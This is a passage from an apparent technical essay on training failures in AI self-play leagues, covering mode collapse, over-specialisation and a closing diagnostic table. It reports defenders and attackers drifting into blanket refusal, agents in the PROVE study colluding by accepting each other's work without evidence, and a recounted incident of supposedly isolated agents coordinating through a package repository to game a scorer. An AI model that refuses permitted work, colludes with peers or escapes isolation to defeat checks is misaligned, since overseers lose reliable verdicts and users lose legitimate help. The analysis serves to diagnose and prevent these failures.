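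A handicap also weakens the pressure to improve. Cartlidge and Bullock found that with low λ, the two sides could stay closely matched at a mediocre level. The best setting changes during a run, and they had no way to adjust it automatically. A later method automatically raises or lowers λ to hold the average score near a target. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) describes that method and introduces another, which replaces some of the leading population's best players with its worst and does the opposite in the trailing population. In the number game, the new method kept the sides engaged more reliably and found solutions about as well.

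At λ = 0.5, the reward is 4x(1 − x), which has the same shape as AlphaStar's weighting towards even matches. AlphaStar uses the weighting to choose a learner's opponents, whereas Cartlidge and Bullock use the reward to change what the opponents learn. Choosing opponents is safer for oversight, because a developer wouldn't want to deploy an evaluator trained to miss a quarter of the tricks it sees. Any handicap should therefore be limited to players that exist only for training.

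### Mode collapse in adversarial networks

A player can also keep winning while its behaviour narrows to one or a few strategies, so its opponents stop learning anything new. This is *mode collapse*, a familiar problem in generative adversarial networks.

Suppose half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, and the generator has learned to produce cats perfectly but never produces dogs. By the formula given earlier, the best discriminator scores a cat at 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3 and a dog at 1, because every picture of a dog is real. The generator can therefore triple its score by switching to dogs. Once the discriminator adapts, the generator switches back. The generator is rewarded for each picture separately, so it gets no extra reward for making pictures that differ from one another.

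Bricman took his idea of looking ahead from *unrolled* networks, which train the generator against the discriminator's simulated reply. In the example, this makes the switch to dogs much less attractive, because it would earn only 1/3 after that reply, while an even mixture of cats and dogs would earn 1/2. Bricman gave the look-ahead to the evaluator, but to prevent mode collapse, the player whose outputs are narrowing needs it.

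Another remedy is to train against past versions of the opponent and average their scores. Suppose the generator faces one discriminator from its cat phase and one from its dog phase. Cats score 1/3 from the first and 1 from the second, and dogs the reverse, so both average 2/3 and the generator gains nothing by switching. But every mixture of cats and dogs also averages 2/3, so this method removes the incentive to swing between narrow strategies without rewarding variety. Other methods instead average a network's own past weights and penalize it for moving far from that average, which is close to how AdvGame uses averaged copies.

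A further technique shows the discriminator a whole batch of pictures, so it can reject one that contains too many near-duplicates.

Using past versions is the easiest technique to apply to leagues, since a league already stores them. Looking ahead faces the same obstacles with language models as in Bricman's proposal. Scoring whole batches is practical for exploiters, which are meant to find many different weaknesses. It suits the main agent less well, because a user wants a good answer even if it resembles the previous one.

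### A language model that narrows by itself

An attacker's attacks can become less varied even when its opponent doesn't change. Tava compared training against a defender that learned with training against one that stayed frozen. Variety was measured as the average distance between numerical representations of the text of attacks on the same target, divided by the untrained attacker's average. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the learning defender retained 89% of its original variety, and the one facing the frozen defender retained 50%. The defender's updates delayed the loss of variety, which fits the earlier finding that Self-RedTeam's attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

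The collapse probably comes from rewarding attacks only for success. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were more similar to each other than attacks were overall. Attacks that most resembled a previous success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled a failure. Even a modest advantage compounds quickly in a simplified model where each tactic's share grows in proportion to its success. If a tactic that works 30% of the time competes with one that works 20% of the time, it would rise from half of all attacks to 99% in 12 updates.

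Halving the learning rate made little difference, so a few oversized updates don't seem to be the cause. But each condition had only one run, and Tava did not test whether changing the reward would preserve variety. Training against varied opponents is the better-supported remedy so far, since self-play with a single defender often led GPT-Red's precursors to narrow attacks.

### Strong inside the league, weak outside it

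A league measures its players against one another, so they may neglect any skill that doesn't decide their matches. One of Watson and Pollack's number games gives each player several skills and decides the match on the skill where the two differ most. If there are ten skills, a player wins by being 3 points better at one, even if it is 2 points worse at each of the other nine and therefore worse overall. Selection then favours one skill at a time, and generalists don't emerge.

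This can happen even in a game without cycles. Bucci and Pollack (2003), in *Focusing versus Intransitivity*, argue that such narrow focus can cause more trouble than cyclic relationships between players. An evaluator could develop the same narrow focus if one conspicuous feature, such as missing citations, separates most good and bad outputs in its league. It would win its matches by checking citations, and its other checks would deteriorate.

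Tests inside the league can't reveal this. AlphaStar's trouble with unusual human strategies and KataGo's trouble with newly trained attackers appeared only when they played opponents from outside their training.

Players can also settle into a *mediocre stable state*, where neither side pushes the other to improve. Cartlidge and Bullock produced one in a game where hosts had to match a parasite's bits. Each contest used mainly either the positions where the parasite had ones or those where it had zeros. A host could specialise in one kind of contest or become a generalist with a reasonable chance in both.

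With the ordinary reward, hosts switched between the two specialisms. *Resource sharing* splits the point for beating an opponent among all the players that beat it, which rewards unusual skills. It stopped the switching, but the hosts divided into two groups of specialists. As a population, they kept winning about half of their contests and never found the generalist strategy. Handicapping the parasites at λ = 0.5 did produce generalists, with or without resource sharing.

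Fixing narrowness across the population can therefore leave each player narrow. A panel of specialist evaluators might perform acceptably together, even though any one of them would be easy to exploit alone. This problem is hard to detect from the payoff table, because two healthy, improving sides would also produce win rates near 50%. Developers need scores on outside cases to tell the difference.

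Some proposals combine cooperation with competition to keep both sides improving. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe a 1998 method with two populations of solvers, one friendly and one hostile. A test earns reward if the friendly solvers can pass it and the hostile ones can't, so an impossible test earns nothing. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites a 2019 result in which combining cooperation and competition increased complexity more than either alone might suggest.

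### Refusing everything

For a defender or evaluator, the cheapest way not to lose is to reject whatever arrives. Suppose a defender earns 1 for resisting a harmful request and up to 1 for a good answer to a harmless one. It currently resists 80% of harmful requests and averages 0.9 on harmless ones. If b is the share of harmless requests, refusing everything would earn 1 − b, compared with

0.8(1 − b) + 0.9b.

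Refusal earns a higher reward when b, the share of harmless requests, is below about 18%. Bullwinkel and colleagues made half of their defender's training requests harmless, which is well above the threshold in this example.

A test for excessive refusals should include the right kinds of harmless requests, as well as enough of them. Tava tested for excessive refusals with 56 ordinary instructions. A defender could pass such a test and still refuse a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Similarly, an evaluator trained only on conventional examples of good work could learn to reject anything original.

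Attackers can refuse too. In Self-RedTeam's runs with Llama 3.1, one attacker began declining to rewrite requests at around step 200. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's existing tendency to refuse, since the original model declined 25% of such requests and the Qwen attackers did not develop the problem. A refusing attacker gives its defender nothing to practise on, so the rate of successful attacks falls while the defender's training stops. Developers who track only that rate would mistake this for progress.

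### When both sides gain from a bad verdict

*Collusion* means that players who are supposed to check each other settle on behaviour that raises both their rewards and defeats the check. They can do this without planning or communicating.

A strictly zero-sum reward rules this out for two players. If their rewards always add up to the same number, any change in their joint behaviour satisfies

Δ(agent's reward) + Δ(evaluator's reward) = 0.

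Bricman considered whether the players in an oversight league might collude. He argued that the agent and the evaluator can't both gain from colluding, so at least one has no reason to take part. He also pointed out that the evaluator's training rewards accurate estimates of what people want, and inflated grades would make those estimates less accurate.

The two reasons are hard to combine. An evaluator rewarded for accuracy gains from giving good work a high score, and so does the agent, so the game isn't zero-sum. The protection then comes from accuracy, and it extends only as far as someone checks it. Suppose the evaluator earns a bonus b for accepting work, perhaps because developers want to discourage needless rejections, and loses L if a check exposes bad work that it accepted. When checks cover a share c of cases, accepting bad work pays if

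b > cL.

With checks on 5% of cases, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the bonus.

Sharing one set of weights between the roles weakens the zero-sum argument further. The two roles' competitive rewards cancel out, so the model's total reward can rise only through added terms, such as Self-RedTeam's reward for correct format. Self-RedTeam preserves the contest by training each role on its own reward. The contest would disappear if developers credited both roles with the total. Two copies of one model might also coordinate without exchanging messages, because they tend to respond to the same input in the same way.

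A zero-sum reward across a whole league does little to prevent collusion, because two players can still gain at a third's expense. Handicaps can also encourage collusion, since they reward a player for losing some of its matches. Cartlidge and Bullock note that λ below 0.5 would encourage cooperation between hosts and parasites. At 0.5, they saw no collusion in the matching game, and the parasites remained hard to match.

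### Agents that stop checking each other

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a shared reward can undermine mutual checking. In the game it studies, two language-model agents each complete a task and then judge the other's work, over ten episodes. An agent may accept the other's work only after receiving the complete work log. But the logs run to thousands of characters and each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule requires them to reject the work every time.

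Both agents share a reward of 10 for each verdict that matches the truth. The work is correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it without evidence earns 8.7 per verdict on average, while rejecting it earns 1.3. The agents remember this feedback and write notes to themselves after each episode. They follow the rule at first, then reinterpret it in their notes and begin accepting work without evidence. An earlier study of the game found that agents started accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models.

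Punishing mistaken acceptances is a fragile solution. If a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, accepting bad work needs an additional penalty of at least

(4p − 2) / (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the work is correct. The penalty is about 11 at 87% and 36 at 95%, so it has to grow as the agents become more competent.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the model with a reward for using evidence. Accepting without the log scores −1 whether or not the work is correct, and rejecting without it scores 0. With the log, a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so an agent that never seeks evidence gives up the chance of a reward. After fewer than 200 training interactions with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. Their task success did not detectably change. When the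 log arrived, the trained agents accepted as often as before, so they had not learned to reject everything.

The untrained agents' verdicts were usually right, and accepting work from a reliable colleague isn't unreasonable. But an agent that accepts work without looking won't notice when its partner starts making mistakes, so its approval no longer works as a check. Training also used a program that could confirm whether the log had arrived, and no such program exists for the quality of an essay.

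The experiment shows that agents can collude without being told to cheat or intending to deceive. But these two agents did the same job, and they learned to collude through memory and feedback, without any change to their weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an agent and an evaluator that train together would also learn to collude.

Agents can also collude with each other against an evaluator. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test used a package repository as a message board and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that the agents were trying to make the test's scorer pass tasks that could not be solved. A league whose exploiters can exchange messages would face a similar risk.

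The table lists the failures alongside tests that can help tell them apart.

| Failure | Symptom | Likely cause | Diagnostic test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | New versions beat the latest opponent but lose to older ones | Forgetting, or a game with no single best strategy | Play each version against the whole archive | Train against past versions; randomise if the game itself is cyclic |
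| Disengagement | Win rates near 0% or 100%; most groups get identical rewards | One side has an advantage or learns faster | Give the losing side weaker opponents and see if it improves | Even matches, graded rewards, handicaps for training-only players |
| Mode collapse | Outputs grow alike while success holds steady or rises | Reward for success alone; too few kinds of opponent | Track the distance between outputs and the share of the commonest tactic | Varied opponents, rewards for novelty, resets |
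| Over-specialisation | Good results in the league, poor results elsewhere | A few skills decide most matches | Test against held-out opponents and a newly trained exploiter | Exploiters with different aims and starting points |
| Mediocre stable state | Balanced win rates, but no progress on outside tests | Specialists cover for one another | Test each player alone on outside cases | Moderate the opponents' rewards; change the tasks |
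| Blanket refusal | Few successful attacks, but little good work accepted | Only wrong acceptances cost reward | Measure acceptance of varied, known good work | Reward correct acceptances as well as correct rejections |
| Collusion | More acceptances with less checking | Both sides gain from the same bad verdict | Insert bad work with known answers; swap in an unfamiliar partner | Separate models, rewards for evidence, trusted answers |
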